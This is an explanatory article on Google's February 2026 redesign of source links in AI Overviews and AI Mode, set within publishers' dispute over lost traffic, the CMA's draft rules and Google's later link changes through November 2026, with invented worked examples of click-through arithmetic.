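# Google's February 2026 change to links in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the dispute with publishers

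## What are AI Overviews and AI Mode, and why do their links matter?

AI Overviews and AI Mode are Google Search features that answer queries in prose written by Gemini, Google's family of AI models. An AI Overview is a summary on the results page, usually at the top, above the list of web pages. AI Mode is a conversational search that replaces that list with a written answer. Both link to the pages they cite. On 17 February 2026, Google announced a new design for these links. At the time, website owners and regulators were complaining that the answers keep readers from visiting the sites they cite.

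The complaints come mostly from publishers, a term used here more broadly than in everyday speech. The Competition and Markets Authority, the United Kingdom's competition regulator, applies it in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) to everyone who makes content available on the web, from a newspaper to a plumber with a page of advice on dripping taps.

### From a query to an AI Overview

Both features run on ordinary search. Google's crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, copies web pages into an index. When somebody types a query, Google's ranking systems pick pages from the index and put them in order. Each unpaid link in that list is an organic result. For the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which Google uses as an example in its guide for website owners, a gardening magazine's page on dandelions might appear as an organic result. A weedkiller brand's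 link labeled "Sponsored" would not be one, because the brand paid for it.

Google then decides whether this searcher also gets an AI Overview. According to its explainer *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the summary should add something to the ordinary results, and Google should have high confidence in its quality. Google tries to avoid showing summaries for explicit or dangerous topics and for unusual searches on which the web has little good material. They may also be missing for breaking news. The lawn question easily meets these conditions. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US queries through Google in March and April 2026, and 84.3% of those that began with "how" produced an AI Overview. Searchers cannot turn the feature off, but after a search they can use Google's "Web" filter to reduce the results page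 to text links.

To write the summary, the model generates several queries related to the one the person typed and runs them at the same time, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn, Google's examples of these extra queries cover the best weedkillers, ways of weeding without chemicals, and how to prevent weeds. Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, described an AI Overview as a normal search plus a few fan-out queries, with a summary on top, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* (2026).

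Google then gives the retrieved pages to the model to base its answer on, a step called grounding. A model asked about weedkillers can then use a page that a university's gardening department updated last month, instead of relying only on patterns from training data that may be years old. Unlike training, grounding doesn't change the model itself, so Google needs the publisher's page again each time an answer draws on it.

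Grounding makes an answer easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it's right. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they collected into 98,020 factual claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited pages. They found support for 89.0%. Another 7.0% had no counterpart in the text they could retrieve, and for the remaining 4.1% the sources contradicted the claim or each other. (The total exceeds 100% because of rounding.) Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 of these verdicts and agreed with 98. Roughly one claim in nine therefore lacks clear support, and readers have to open the sources to find out which claims those are.

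Finally, Google adds the source links. The median AI Overview in the same data had eight links, and the range was one to 32. A page qualifies if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet of it, the short extract under an organic result. Its site must also be included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's free tool where site owners see search statistics and set some controls.

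A page doesn't have to rank high in the organic results to be cited in an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. They take this as a sign that Google selects sources for its summaries by a mechanism separate from its ranking. Fan-out could also explain the result, since a page on chemical-free weeding could rank near the top for one of the extra queries and far down for the original. Their comparison covers only the results page for the original query, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, a site on page three, where searchers were unlikely to find it, can gain a link, and a summary of the top-ranked site's advice may appear above that site's own result.

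### How AI Mode differs

Like AI Overviews, AI Mode retrieves pages, grounds its answer in them and attaches links, but it goes further by running many searches at once across subtopics and adding material from Google's own databases, including shopping data. It also uses earlier turns of the conversation as context. In Google's example, a user who asks for a comparison of cats and dogs can follow up with "Which one lives longer?" and get an answer about cats and dogs. Google expected AI Mode to answer far more queries than AI Overviews do, and to show a list of web links when its confidence is low. The same query can produce different links in each feature because the two may use different models and techniques, according to Google's *AI features and your website*.

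Readers can still scroll past an AI Overview to the organic results, but AI Mode doesn't list them. This matters to publishers because their sites depend on the source links in an AI Mode answer for visitors, and therefore on where Google puts those links and how they look.

When Google launched AI Mode as an experiment in March 2025, the live product showed fewer links than Google's demonstration. In the demonstration, an answer about sleep trackers had a row of links under its first paragraph, a column of links to the right, and a small link icon at the end of each paragraph. The journalist Casey Newton tried the live product for Platformer's *Google's new AI Mode is a preview of the future of search*. His searches for spring break destinations and for houseplants that clean the air returned the right-hand column but no links in the body of the answer. Robby Stein, a Google vice president,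 had warned him about the difference and said more links were coming. Newton was glad to see the web still present, but doubted that showing people plenty of links would make them click.

The two features have since become less distinct. On phones, users can expand an AI Overview and continue into an AI Mode conversation. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), told investors on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had combined the two into "one seamless Search experience".

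### Launch dates and scale

AI Overviews began in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment called Search Generative Experience. Google renamed it and launched it to users in the United States in May 2024, according to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). AI Mode followed in March 2025, at first for paying subscribers who opted in. Google released it more widely in the US in May 2025, along with a newer Gemini model, according to PPC Land's *AI Mode*, and expanded it globally that October.

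Google reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). Pichai said that AI Mode had passed 1 billion by July and that Google's AI features were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week". Spread across 2.5 billion users, two billion clicks a week would be less than one click each, and nine billion would be between three and four. Pichai did not say how many clicks the same searches would have produced without AI answers, which is the comparison publishers care about.

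User counts also don't show how many searches produce an AI Overview, since a person who sees one a month counts the same as a person who sees fifty. Google tells site owners only that AI Overviews "often don't trigger", so outsiders have had to estimate the share. Semrush, a firm that sells search-marketing software, once found them on 13.14% of results pages, a share that has since risen unevenly across subjects, according to Rijo. Xu and colleagues found a similar share, 13.7%, in spring 2026, but the rate in their data varies enormously between kinds of query.

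| Kind of query (Xu and colleagues, US, March–April 2026) | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| All queries | 13.7% |
| Questions | 64.7% |
| Everything except questions | 9.5% |
| Two words long | 3.4% |
| Six or more words long | 58.1% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 46.1% |
| Sports | 9.8% |

Questions made up under 8% of the list. If they made up half of it and both rates stayed the same, the overall share would rise from 13.7% to about 37% without any change by Google. Published estimates differ mainly because studies use different mixes of searches. Some record what a panel of people type, so they count each search as often as people make it, including the many short searches by users who only want to reach a particular site. Others use a chosen list, often of questions or phrases of commercial interest, and usually count each phrase once.

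Trending queries fall somewhere in between. Real people typed them, but they reached the list because interest in them was high or had jumped, and just over half concerned sport. Some queries trended on several days, and when Xu and colleagues counted each query only once, their figure rose from 13.7% to 16.0%. None of these figures is the overall rate for Google searches. A site that publishes how-to guides probably sees something closer to the rate for questions than to any average.

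Search queries may be getting longer. Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that Pichai said in October 2026 that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches. If people start typing longer queries into the ordinary search box too, more of their searches will probably bring up a summary, since long queries tend to do so.

### Pages in exchange for visitors

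Much of the open web grew up on an informal exchange in which sites let Google copy their pages for free and Google sent them readers. The sites made money from those readers through advertising or subscriptions. The CMA refers to this arrangement when it writes of "the web traffic needed to monetise content" and of a "fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers.

The dispute involves four terms for measuring traffic. An outbound click takes the searcher from Google to another website, not counting clicks on ads. Clicking the gardening magazine's organic result counts, but clicking through to Google's own image search does not. A link's click-through rate is the number of clicks on it divided by the number of times Google showed it, so a link shown 1,000 times and clicked 40 times has a rate of 4%. A zero-click search ends without a visit to any outside site, as when someone reads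 in an AI Overview that early autumn is a good time to reseed a lawn and then closes the tab. Such searches existed before AI answers; people have long looked up the weather on Google without opening a weather site. Referral traffic means visits that reach a site through a link on another service. If 600 of the magazine's 1,000 daily visits start on Google Search, those 600 are its referral traffic from Google.

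An AI Overview uses a publisher's page even if the reader never opens it, but the ads on that page earn money only when someone does. Xu and colleagues found that at least 50.6% of the pages cited in AI Overviews carried display ads, and Google's own search ads continued to appear beside the summaries. Google responds that the remaining visits are better, that people who click from a results page with an AI Overview tend to spend more time on the site, and that users of the feature visit a wider range of websites.

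Some invented numbers show how the two arguments meet. Suppose Google shows the gardening magazine's organic links in one million searches a month, with a click-through rate of 4%. Every 1,000 visits bring $20 from advertising, and one visitor in 1,000 buys a $50 subscription. Now AI Overviews appear on half of those searches, and there the click-through rate of the organic links drops to 2%. (How far it drops in reality is a matter of measurement, and of dispute.)

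| Invented example, per month | Visits | Advertising | Subscriptions | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI Overviews | 40,000 | $800 | $2,000 | $2,800 |
| AI Overviews on half the searches, magazine not cited | 30,000 | $600 | $1,500 | $2,100 |
| The same, with a source link that 0.4% of searchers click | 32,000 | $640 | $1,600 | $2,240 |

The magazine loses a quarter of its income from search, while its writers cost as much as before. Being cited recovers a fifth of the loss. To recover all of it through clicks alone, the source link's click-through rate, which a new link design could change, would have to be 2% instead of the 0.4% in the example. The gap could also close if visits are now more valuable, as Google argues, but each would have to be worth about 1.7 times as much as before, because the searches with AI Overviews now yield 12,000 visits instead of 20,000.

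## What did Google change in February 2026, and how was it received?

Robby Stein, the Google vice president who had said when AI Mode launched that more links were coming, announced the new link design on X on 17 February 2026. *Google AI results will display links more prominently* (Drecksler, 2026) reproduces his post in full. Stein wrote that on desktop, groups of links in AI Overviews and AI Mode would "automatically appear in a pop-up as you hover over them". Google would also show "more descriptive and prominent link icons" within the answers on both desktop and mobile. He said Google's testing had found the new interface "more engaging, making it easier to get to great content across the web", but he gave no figures and did not describe the testing.

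The pop-ups began reaching users the same day, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026). Stein announced only a change to how links are displayed. The AI Overview stayed directly under the search box, and Google did not withhold any of the answer to encourage clicks, as PhoneArena's *Google is changing AI overviews in search results* pointed out.

### Before and after on desktop

The older design put source links in a column to the right of AI Overviews. Google added this column in August 2024, when it published *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*. The text of the answer also had small link icons, but in April 2025 clicking one opened the links at the side rather than a website, according to Search Engine Land's *Google officially rolls out links in AI Overviews*. Some AI Overviews also had underlined words that started another Google search when clicked.

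By November 2025, clicking an icon in an AI Overview rearranged the cards in the right-hand column. In an example from Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025), the cards for two food sites swapped places. AI Mode worked similarly, but a click only highlighted the matching sources on the right.

Suppose the person with the weedy lawn reads that early autumn is a good time to reseed and wants to check the source. In the old design, she clicked the icon after that sentence, which kept her on Google, then found the card that had moved or lit up in the right-hand column and clicked it to reach the site. She could skip the first click by going straight to the column, but then she had to guess which card belonged to the sentence. In the new design, she hovers over the icon, a pop-up opens with the sources for that passage, and one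 click on a card takes her to the site.

The screenshot Stein posted had clusters of icons next to particular statements and a pop-up with a vertical list of sources, according to *Google makes links more visible in AI Overviews and AI Mode* in The Keyword (a news site, not Google's blog of the same name). Each entry gave the site's name, a short line about the page and a thumbnail image. Southern, in *Google Says Links Will Be More Visible In AI Overviews*, also noticed favicons, the small site logos that browsers put on tabs. Exposure Ninja, a marketing agency, tried dozens of searches for its 2026 article *Will Google's New AI Hover Links Actually Increase CTR?* and found that the entries also included the linked article's headline.

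These accounts differ on where the pop-up appears. The Keyword puts it on the right of the screen, and Exposure Ninja puts it in the center, where it is hard to miss. Perhaps it opens near whichever icon the pointer touches. PhoneArena's writer still saw the old column of sources on one side after the change and wondered what the pop-up was for.

One answer is that the column had room for only a few sources. Exposure Ninja describes it as three links stacked in a sidebar with little context, and says most people scrolled past them unless they recognized a logo or a product. The agency gives no data on how many people scrolled past. The median AI Overview collected by Xu and colleagues had eight links, so with three in view, the other five stayed hidden until the reader did something to bring them up, and moving a pointer is less work than clicking.

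### What phone users got

The pop-ups were for desktop only because they required hovering with a pointer. Phone users got the more descriptive and prominent icons, but still had to tap to see the sources. They had done so since 2024, when Google added site icons at the top right of the AI Overview that opened the list of links. According to Search Engine Roundtable, by mid-2026 tapping a citation in the text opened a vertical list of sources, and Google was testing a row of swipeable cards at the bottom of the screen. In both designs, users had to tap again to open a website.

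This limits how much the pop-ups could help publishers. Exposure Ninja estimates that about 65% of searches happen on phones and 35% on desktop. In the invented example of the gardening magazine, the source link needed a click-through rate of 2% instead of 0.4% to make up for the lost visits. If phone users kept clicking at 0.4%, desktop users would have to click at about 5%, more than twelve times the old rate, for the average to reach 2%. Phones did get the better icons, which might raise the rate there too, but these were the smaller part of the redesign.

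### The tests that came first

Google had been testing hover links for at least eleven weeks. On 1 December 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Hover Style Inline Links* (2025) reported a test in AI Mode that Brodie Clark, who tracks changes to Google's results pages, had recorded on video. When he moved his pointer over a link, cards for the sources appeared on top of the answer. Google had already told the blog that it was testing ways to encourage clicks in AI Mode, but had not said that hover links were one of them.

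A similar design appeared in AI Overviews on 3 February 2026. Harpreet Chatha posted a screenshot on X and asked whether anyone had seen this style of citation before. Sachin Patel and Gagan Ghotra found it within days, and Barry Schwartz, who runs Search Engine Roundtable, then got it to appear in Safari. Hovering over a link icon opened an overlay with cards for the pages cited for that line of text. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported that Google was testing the design heavily but had not fully launched it. Stein announced it two weeks after Chatha's post.

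Drecksler thought Google had probably made the change to appease publishers and regulators. The Keyword first suggested that it could be a response to their concerns, then stated further down the same page that it was one. Stein gave no such reason. The CMA published draft rules for Google on 28 January and listed "ineffective attribution" of publishers' content among its concerns. The draft could have affected when Google launched the design, but it can't have prompted the idea, because Google was already testing hover cards in December, eight weeks before the draft came out. General pressure over lost traffic is a more plausible motive, since it existed well before December.

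### Reactions from search specialists and the technology press

People who follow Google's results pages professionally mostly liked the design. Schwartz expected it to make searchers more likely to click through to websites than the older version did, as he had predicted for the December test. But he wrote that he would "love to see the data", and a few days before the launch he had asked whether any of Google's experiments with links worked. Lily Ray, a search-optimization specialist, had also been seeing the new cards and was "REALLY hoping it sticks".

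In *Google is making source links a bit more clickable in AI Overviews*, Schoon, at the technology site 9to5Google, noted that critics had accused Google of "burying" links to the web, and welcomed any change that made them more prominent. The design meets that low standard, but more visible links may not get many more clicks. By October, after further rounds of changes, Schwartz (2026) had the impression that efforts to drive clicks from AI search "continue to fail" (*Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*).

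The sceptics had two good arguments. PhoneArena argued that the pop-up changes nothing for a reader who already has the answer. A site gains only if somebody clicks, and the summary still removes most of the reason to click. PhoneArena said the pop-up might help in a long answer, where the reader has scrolled away from the sources at the side, but did not expect most sites to notice a difference. In a poll of its readers, two of the 64 who voted expected the change to bring websites more traffic, and 59 chose the option that it wouldn't and that Google knew it. The poll was small and its answers were loaded, so it shows little beyond the mood of the page's readers.

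Drecksler, who edits an e-commerce newsletter, objected that the remedy was too small. He gave the hypothetical example of a site whose daily visitors from Google had fallen from 10,000 to 1,000. If better links raised that to 2,000, its search traffic would double but still be 80% below where it started. Any site with large losses could similarly see a big percentage gain without recovering most of the traffic it lost. Drecksler also thought Google was taking a risk, because publishers who get few visitors have less reason to let Google use their pages.

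A third objection, in March, concerned the pop-up itself. AI Mode also had ordinary links, which took readers straight to a website when an answer mentioned a brand. Clark spotted Google testing the new pop-up on those links, so that a reader who clicked one got a card and had to click again. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Changing Some Links To Overlay Cards* (2026) reported the test. Schwartz expected it to reduce traffic to those sites, though he could see that Google might want its links to behave consistently. His two opinions are consistent, because a card that opens on hover is better than an icon that led only to a side column but worse than a link that led to the site.

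### Advice from marketers

Exposure Ninja's article mixes observation with a sales pitch. Charlie Marchant, the agency's chief executive, thought click-through rates could rise for research-heavy searches and expensive purchases, particularly among people buying for their employers, because they mostly search at a desk. She expected little effect where the AI Overview fully answers a simple question. Her guess about who would click is sensible, but the agency had tested only whether the cards appeared, not whether anyone clicked on them. She also suggested that Google might be trying to reduce criticism as much as to send traffic back.

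The rest is advice for companies that want to be seen. The agency tells them to sharpen their headlines, because these appear on the cards, and to try to get other publications to mention their brand. It says every hover is a chance for people to see and remember the brand, even if nobody clicks. The agency sells this kind of work and ends by offering to review the reader's website.

The advice may well be right for a lawnmower company, since someone who remembers the name can buy the mower in a shop. But the gardening magazine earns nothing that day from a reader who looks at its logo on a card and moves on. The agency mentions in passing that a card might satisfy a reader's curiosity instead of prompting a click. If that happens often, a better preview could reduce visits to the magazine's site.

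### What publishers were asking for

When Stein posted, news publishers and their trade bodies were responding to the CMA's consultation on its draft rules. The regulator closed the consultation eight days later, on 25 February, according to PPA (2026), the trade association for British magazine publishers. The responses address the draft rules, not Google's redesign, but several describe what publishers wanted from a source link, and the new design can be compared with that.

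The most detailed request came from the News/Media Alliance (2026), an American body that represents more than 2,200 publishers. It asked the CMA to rule out lists of sources "provided in bulk". The Alliance wanted a direct, visible link to the publisher's page on any sentence or clause in an AI answer that relies materially on the publisher's work, and wherever an answer quotes or names a publisher. It also wanted these links to remain through follow-up questions and changes of format, such as from voice to text. The News Media Association, a separate body whose members publish around 900 British news titles, also asked for clearly visible links in the text. The CMA's draft required "sufficient" attribution, and both organizations wanted "sufficient" changed to "prominent".

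Stein's design only partly provides what the Alliance had in mind, which was a direct link from the words themselves. Icons next to particular statements connect sources to passages better than a column at the side did. But the pop-up still groups several sources together, and readers have to hover over the icon, or tap it on a phone, to see the sources' names and headlines. The test in March would have removed some of AI Mode's direct links.

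Other publishers doubted that the design of links was the real problem. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, argued in *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google's general search services* (2026) that Google wants to keep people on its own pages to show them advertisements. AI Overviews therefore have to satisfy readers, and satisfied readers click less on any attribution links. On this view, a better link works against the purpose of the page. DMG Media infers that purpose from Google's business model and cites no internal evidence for it. Google also has a reason to send readers to other websites, since its answers depend on sites that can afford to keep publishing. Still, the argument explains why a publisher might be unimpressed by a new pop-up.

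Five organizations that represent or regulate independent and online publishers went further. In Impress' *Response to the Competition and Market Authority's (CMA) Consultation*, they asked for a rule requiring AI search features to send traffic to publishers rather than replace them. Some of their members depend on search for up to 90% of their visits. Under such a rule, Google's compliance would depend on how many readers it sends to publishers, regardless of how its links look.

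### What "more engaging" could mean

The only evidence Stein gave for the design was that testing had shown it to be "more engaging". Southern singled out the phrase and left open whether publishers would get more clicks. Google did not specify whether "engaging" referred to hovers, clicks, or longer visits.

If the claim refers to hovers, the new design almost guarantees that it is true. The old icons required a click, while the new ones open a pop-up as soon as a pointer rests on them, even if the user is only scrolling past. Any count of opened pop-ups would therefore jump on the first day, but hovers aren't visits. Under the rules in Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, even clicking to expand a thumbnail or a list of questions doesn't count as a click, because the user stays on Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions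 & Positions* reported that in AI Mode, too, the clicks that count are those on links to outside pages.

Hovering over a link may well count as an impression, meaning one showing of a link. Google counts an impression for a link in an AI Overview once the user has scrolled or expanded it into view. In June 2026, John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for Google, explained that a link the user has to activate counts only after the user does so, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Mueller Explains How AI Search Impressions Get Counted*. Neither Mueller nor the help page mentions hovering, but a link inside a pop-up seems to fit his description. If so, the new design would add impressions for links that used to stay hidden, and a site's click-through rate could fall while its clicks rose.

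The gardening magazine can illustrate this with another set of invented numbers, for the same searches under each design.

| Invented example, desktop, one month | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups opened that include the magazine | 0 | 3,000 |
| Impressions of its source links | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Clicks through to the magazine | 20 | 21 |
| Click-through rate | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Visits in which the reader doesn't quickly go back | 15 | 14 |

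Google could truthfully call the new design more engaging because of the 3,000 pop-ups, even though the magazine would have had one more visit but one fewer reader who stayed on its site.

The rest of Stein's sentence, about getting to content across the web, suggests that he meant clicks, but he wrote only that the design made it easier to get there. Google has made stronger claims for two other link designs. In August 2024 it reported that an experiment with links in the text of AI Overviews was "driving higher traffic to publisher sites". In May 2026, in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, it wrote that people in early testing were "significantly more likely to click" links labeled as their own news subscriptions. Google gave no numbers for either claim, and Stein was writing in an informal post on X, so the softer wording in February doesn't prove that clicks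 failed to rise.

Google has also used "engagement" to mean use of AI Overviews, whether or not people then visited a website. Such use does not by itself benefit publishers. In the same August 2024 post, Google wrote that people with complex questions were "engaging more" and kept coming back for AI Overviews.

The reading about lasting visits is based on Google's preferred measure, quality clicks. In August 2025, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* defined these as clicks after which users don't quickly click back. A card with a headline and a description could plausibly improve that figure by helping readers avoid pages they don't want. The average visit would then get longer partly because there were fewer short ones. The News/Media Alliance distrusts the measure because people who still click after reading a summary are the ones most interested in the subject,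 and would probably have stayed longer than average anyway. The Alliance added that publishers value all human visitors, and asked that they get the data to judge quality for themselves.

Site owners had no good way to find out which meaning was right, because in February 2026 Search Console mixed clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode with clicks from ordinary results. That June, Google began testing a separate report for its AI features with a group of British sites, but the report contained impressions and no clicks.

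## Which other link changes came before and after?

The February pop-ups are one in a long series of changes to Google's source links. When AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024, the links sat at the bottom of the summary, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Said It Made Updates To AI Overviews Links In May* (2025), so a reader who stopped halfway down never saw them. According to the website Liora, Google maintained that a page linked in an AI Overview got more clicks than it would have as an organic result for the same query. Even if that was true, it didn't account for uncited pages whose organic results had moved further down the screen.

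### From the bottom of the answer into the text

In August 2024, Google moved the links into the right-hand column on desktop. Hema Budaraju, who managed products for Google Search, said Google wanted to display them prominently so that people could navigate to the content. Google also promised to prioritize "approaches that drive traffic to relevant websites". On 3 October it began adding links inside the text of the summaries, and said these had sent more traffic to websites in initial tests, as Fortune (2024) reported.

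AI Mode then launched with fewer links than Google had demonstrated. In an August 2025 post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable (2025), Robby Stein explained how Google planned to add more. Google had put carousels (rows of link cards) inside AI Mode answers on desktop and planned to add them on phones. It was also training its model to learn "where and when people are most likely to want to click out", and its long-term goal was to show more links in the text. As evidence, Stein said people were more likely to click links within an answer when they had more context about them, but he gave no numbers.

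A model trained to predict clicks may not credit every source. It might put a link next to a surprising claim about dandelions but not next to a dull one that relies just as heavily on the same gardening magazine. The News/Media Alliance later asked the CMA for links in both cases.

The changes Stein had described arrived in December (Search Engine Land, *Google updates links in AI Mode and expands Web Guide test*). In *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, Stein and Zaidi (2025) announced more links in the text of AI Mode answers, a new design for those links, and short introductions explaining why a page might be worth a visit. Google also expanded Web Guide, which uses AI to sort links into topic groups. Web Guide is closer to traditional search than anything else in the series because links are its main content, but only people who had opted in to the experiment saw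 it.

### Preferred Sources

Google launched Preferred Sources in the United States and India on 12 August 2025. Readers click an icon next to Top Stories, the box of news articles on the results page, and choose sites. Articles from those sites then appear in the box more often if they are fresh and relevant to the search. Osborn (2025) reports in *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* that more than half of the early testers chose four or more sites. Google extended the feature to English-language users worldwide in December 2025 and to all supported languages in April 2026.

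Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news partnerships in Europe, described it as a response to publishers' worries about user trust and about being found among so much other content. She was speaking at a London conference six days before the February redesign. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers* that Google had responded to publishers' separate concern about attribution by putting more links in AI Overviews.

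Google's Stein and Zaidi wrote that when people pick a preferred source, they click to that site twice as much on average. But the feature also shows them the site more often. Suppose a reader sees the gardening magazine in Top Stories ten times a month and clicks once. After she selects it, she sees it twenty times and clicks twice. Her clicks have doubled, but she is no more likely to click on any one link. Some of the magazine's extra links may also have replaced links to other sites.

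In May 2026, Google said people are "twice as likely to click through" to a preferred source. Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google had not shared how it measured this or whether it had accounted for what users were looking for. People choose sites they already like, so they may have been more likely to click on those sites anyway.

Readers had selected nearly 90,000 different sites by December 2025, more than 200,000 by the end of April and more than 345,000 by 27 May. These figures count each site once, however many people chose it. On 27 May, Google announced in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that it was bringing "Preferred" labels to links in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The label makes a familiar name easier to spot, but Google did not say that it would cite the site more often, so the doubling in Top Stories may not occur there. A site must also be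 included in Google's AI features to get the label in them, which gives publishers another reason to stay.

### The five features of May 2026

On 6 May 2026, Budaraju announced five changes to AI Mode and AI Overviews at once.

Google put more links right beside the text they relate to. In Google's example, an answer about cycling the California coast links to a touring guide next to the point about terrain, and to a blog post with training advice next to the point about daily mileage. A reader wondering whether she is fit enough for the ride sees the link to training advice without first opening a pop-up, which gives her more reason to click. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More AI Search Links, Still No Click Data For SEOs* pointed out that the change does nothing for searches that the answer fully satisfies.

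Google introduced a section called "Explore new angles", which suggests further reading at the end of many answers. Someone who has asked how cities add green space might find a case study of a stream restoration in Seoul. This probably gives a better reason to click than an ordinary citation does. According to Google's documentation, as reported by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, the model links to pages that support its answer. Such a page will often repeat what the reader has just read, while the Seoul case study offers something new. However, many readers will leave before they reach the section because it comes at the end.

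Quotations from forums and social media could reduce clicks. In Google's example, a search about photographing the northern lights, the answer quotes a photography forum on exposure time and names the community it links to. A reader who only wanted a camera setting has no need to open the thread. Readers have more reason to visit when people disagree, because they may want to read the replies. Search Engine Journal also saw both possibilities. For practical tips like Google's example, the feature probably gives readers less reason to click, and any visits it does produce go to forums and social networks rather than to most of the publishers who had complained.

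The fourth change added a preview to links in the text on desktop. It shows the name of the site or the title of the page when a reader hovers over a single link, whereas the February pop-ups listed the sources behind an icon. Google had seen that people might hesitate to click if they weren't sure where a link led. Its example is someone renewing a passport, who benefits from knowing that a link goes to the US State Department. The preview can also put readers off sites they don't want, so total clicks could rise or fall, but it shows too little to satisfy much curiosity. Phone users, who do most of the searching, don't get the preview.

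Of the five features, labels on links from a reader's own news subscriptions are the most likely to produce a click, because she already pays for the publication, trusts it, and knows she won't hit a paywall. Google reported only one test result for the five features, which was that people click labeled links more often, but it didn't say what it compared them with. The result shows that the label works if Google compared subscribers' clicks on the same links with and without it. If Google compared them with clicks on links to other publications, the result might only show that people prefer publications they already subscribe to.

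The label helps only publications with subscribers, by sending them readers who already subscribe. That still has value, because subscribers who read more may be less likely to cancel. To get the label, publishers have to help readers link their subscriptions to Google, which Search Engine Journal described as a new dependency on the company.

### Follow-up questions

Thirteen days later, at its annual I/O conference, Google announced changes that could affect clicks more than any of the five. Google's *A new era for AI Search* describes a larger search box that accepts images, files and open browser tabs. It also describes a way for people on desktop and phones to ask a follow-up question directly from an AI Overview, which takes them into AI Mode.

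Suppose the person with the weedy lawn reads the AI Overview and then wonders which weedkillers are safe for her dog. If she types that as a new search, she gets a results page where the gardening magazine may appear in the organic results. If she asks it as a follow-up, she gets another written answer, and the magazine is visible only if that answer includes a source link to it. Google said that links become "even more relevant" as the conversation continues. That is plausible, since the model has more information about what she wants, but she also has fewer ways to reach a website. Marie Haynes, a search consultant who tried the new flow, found that she "didn't have to click on any of these websites", according to PPC Land.

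Google also announced information agents, which watch the web for a user and send a written update when something changes. Paying subscribers were due to get them first, that summer. An apartment hunter could wait for one message from Google instead of checking four listing sites every morning. New booking features, by contrast, end with direct links to the businesses that provide the service. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that critics feared more use of AI would lead to "Google Zero", in which searches stop sending people to websites.

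### Changes from June to December 2026

Google added carousels for developing news stories to AI Overviews in June and to AI Mode in August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026). Google reasoned that people searching for the latest on a topic often want to read an article, but first need some context and a choice of where to go. Its El Niño example shows a little context followed by a prominent row of articles. Most of the other changes added links to already complete answers. With carousels, readers get an introduction and have to click for the full story, which gives them a much better reason to visit a site. The format covers only some searches, though, and will seldom help a magazine that gives the same advice on dandelions every year.

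In September, Peec AI, a company that tracks AI search, reported that the share of AI Overviews with external links in the answer had risen from almost zero to more than 25%. Schwartz (2026) relayed the finding in *Google AI Overviews Showing More External Links*, but said it didn't "feel" right to him. He also disclosed a small investment in the company. Peec AI presumably counted only ordinary links in the text, because Xu and colleagues had already found a median of eight links per AI Overview in the spring.

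A day earlier, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* on a test of links at the bottom of AI Overviews that looked normal but opened AI Mode. A count of links therefore needs to separate links to websites from links back to Google, a distinction Southern (2026) also made in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web*.

Google announced the next set of changes on 15 October, in Budaraju's *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (2026). It said it had made "continued and substantial increases" in links within the text and would now place them "higher up in responses more frequently". It planned to bring the news carousels to more countries and languages, and to add thumbnail images and a "more clickable design" to the links at the end of answers. It was also testing a section for official websites at the top of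 some AI Mode answers. That section should get clicks, since someone who wants an airline refund, for example, has to claim it on the airline's site. But those clicks will go to the airline, not to the travel magazine that explained the passenger's rights. In another test, the names of video creators and publishers linked to profile pages on Google, which adds a step before users reach the creators' and publishers' own sites.

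Five weeks later, Peec AI reported that links in AI Overviews had moved down. On 21 September, the first link in the text was in the opening third of the answer in 76.8% of cases. By 20 November the figure was 51.8%, with noticeable drops around 9 October and 30 October, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer*. The drop around 30 October came two weeks after Google had promised the opposite.

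However, Google may not have moved existing links down. The 76.8% can't be a share of all AI Overviews if only about a quarter had links of the same kind that week, so Peec AI either used a broader definition of a link or left out answers without one. If it left them out, new links could explain the fall. For example, if 77 of 100 answers with links have the first one near the top, and Google adds links lower down in 50 other answers, the share drops to 77 out of 150, or 51%, although no existing link has moved. This example is extreme, but a milder version could account for part of the decline. Even so, the data don't support Google's claim that links would appear higher up.

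The redesigned links at the end of AI Mode answers reached users in late November under the heading "Dive Deeper". A search about the stock market debut of the AI company Anthropic returned an interview with its chief executive, an explanation of the fall in its share price, and an article on what such large listings mean for the economy. Keverenge (2026), in *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode with new 'Dive Deeper' links*, welcomed the variety because it gives people a reason to click. But she noted that readers who have already found their answer may never scroll down to the links.

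### Many designs, few results

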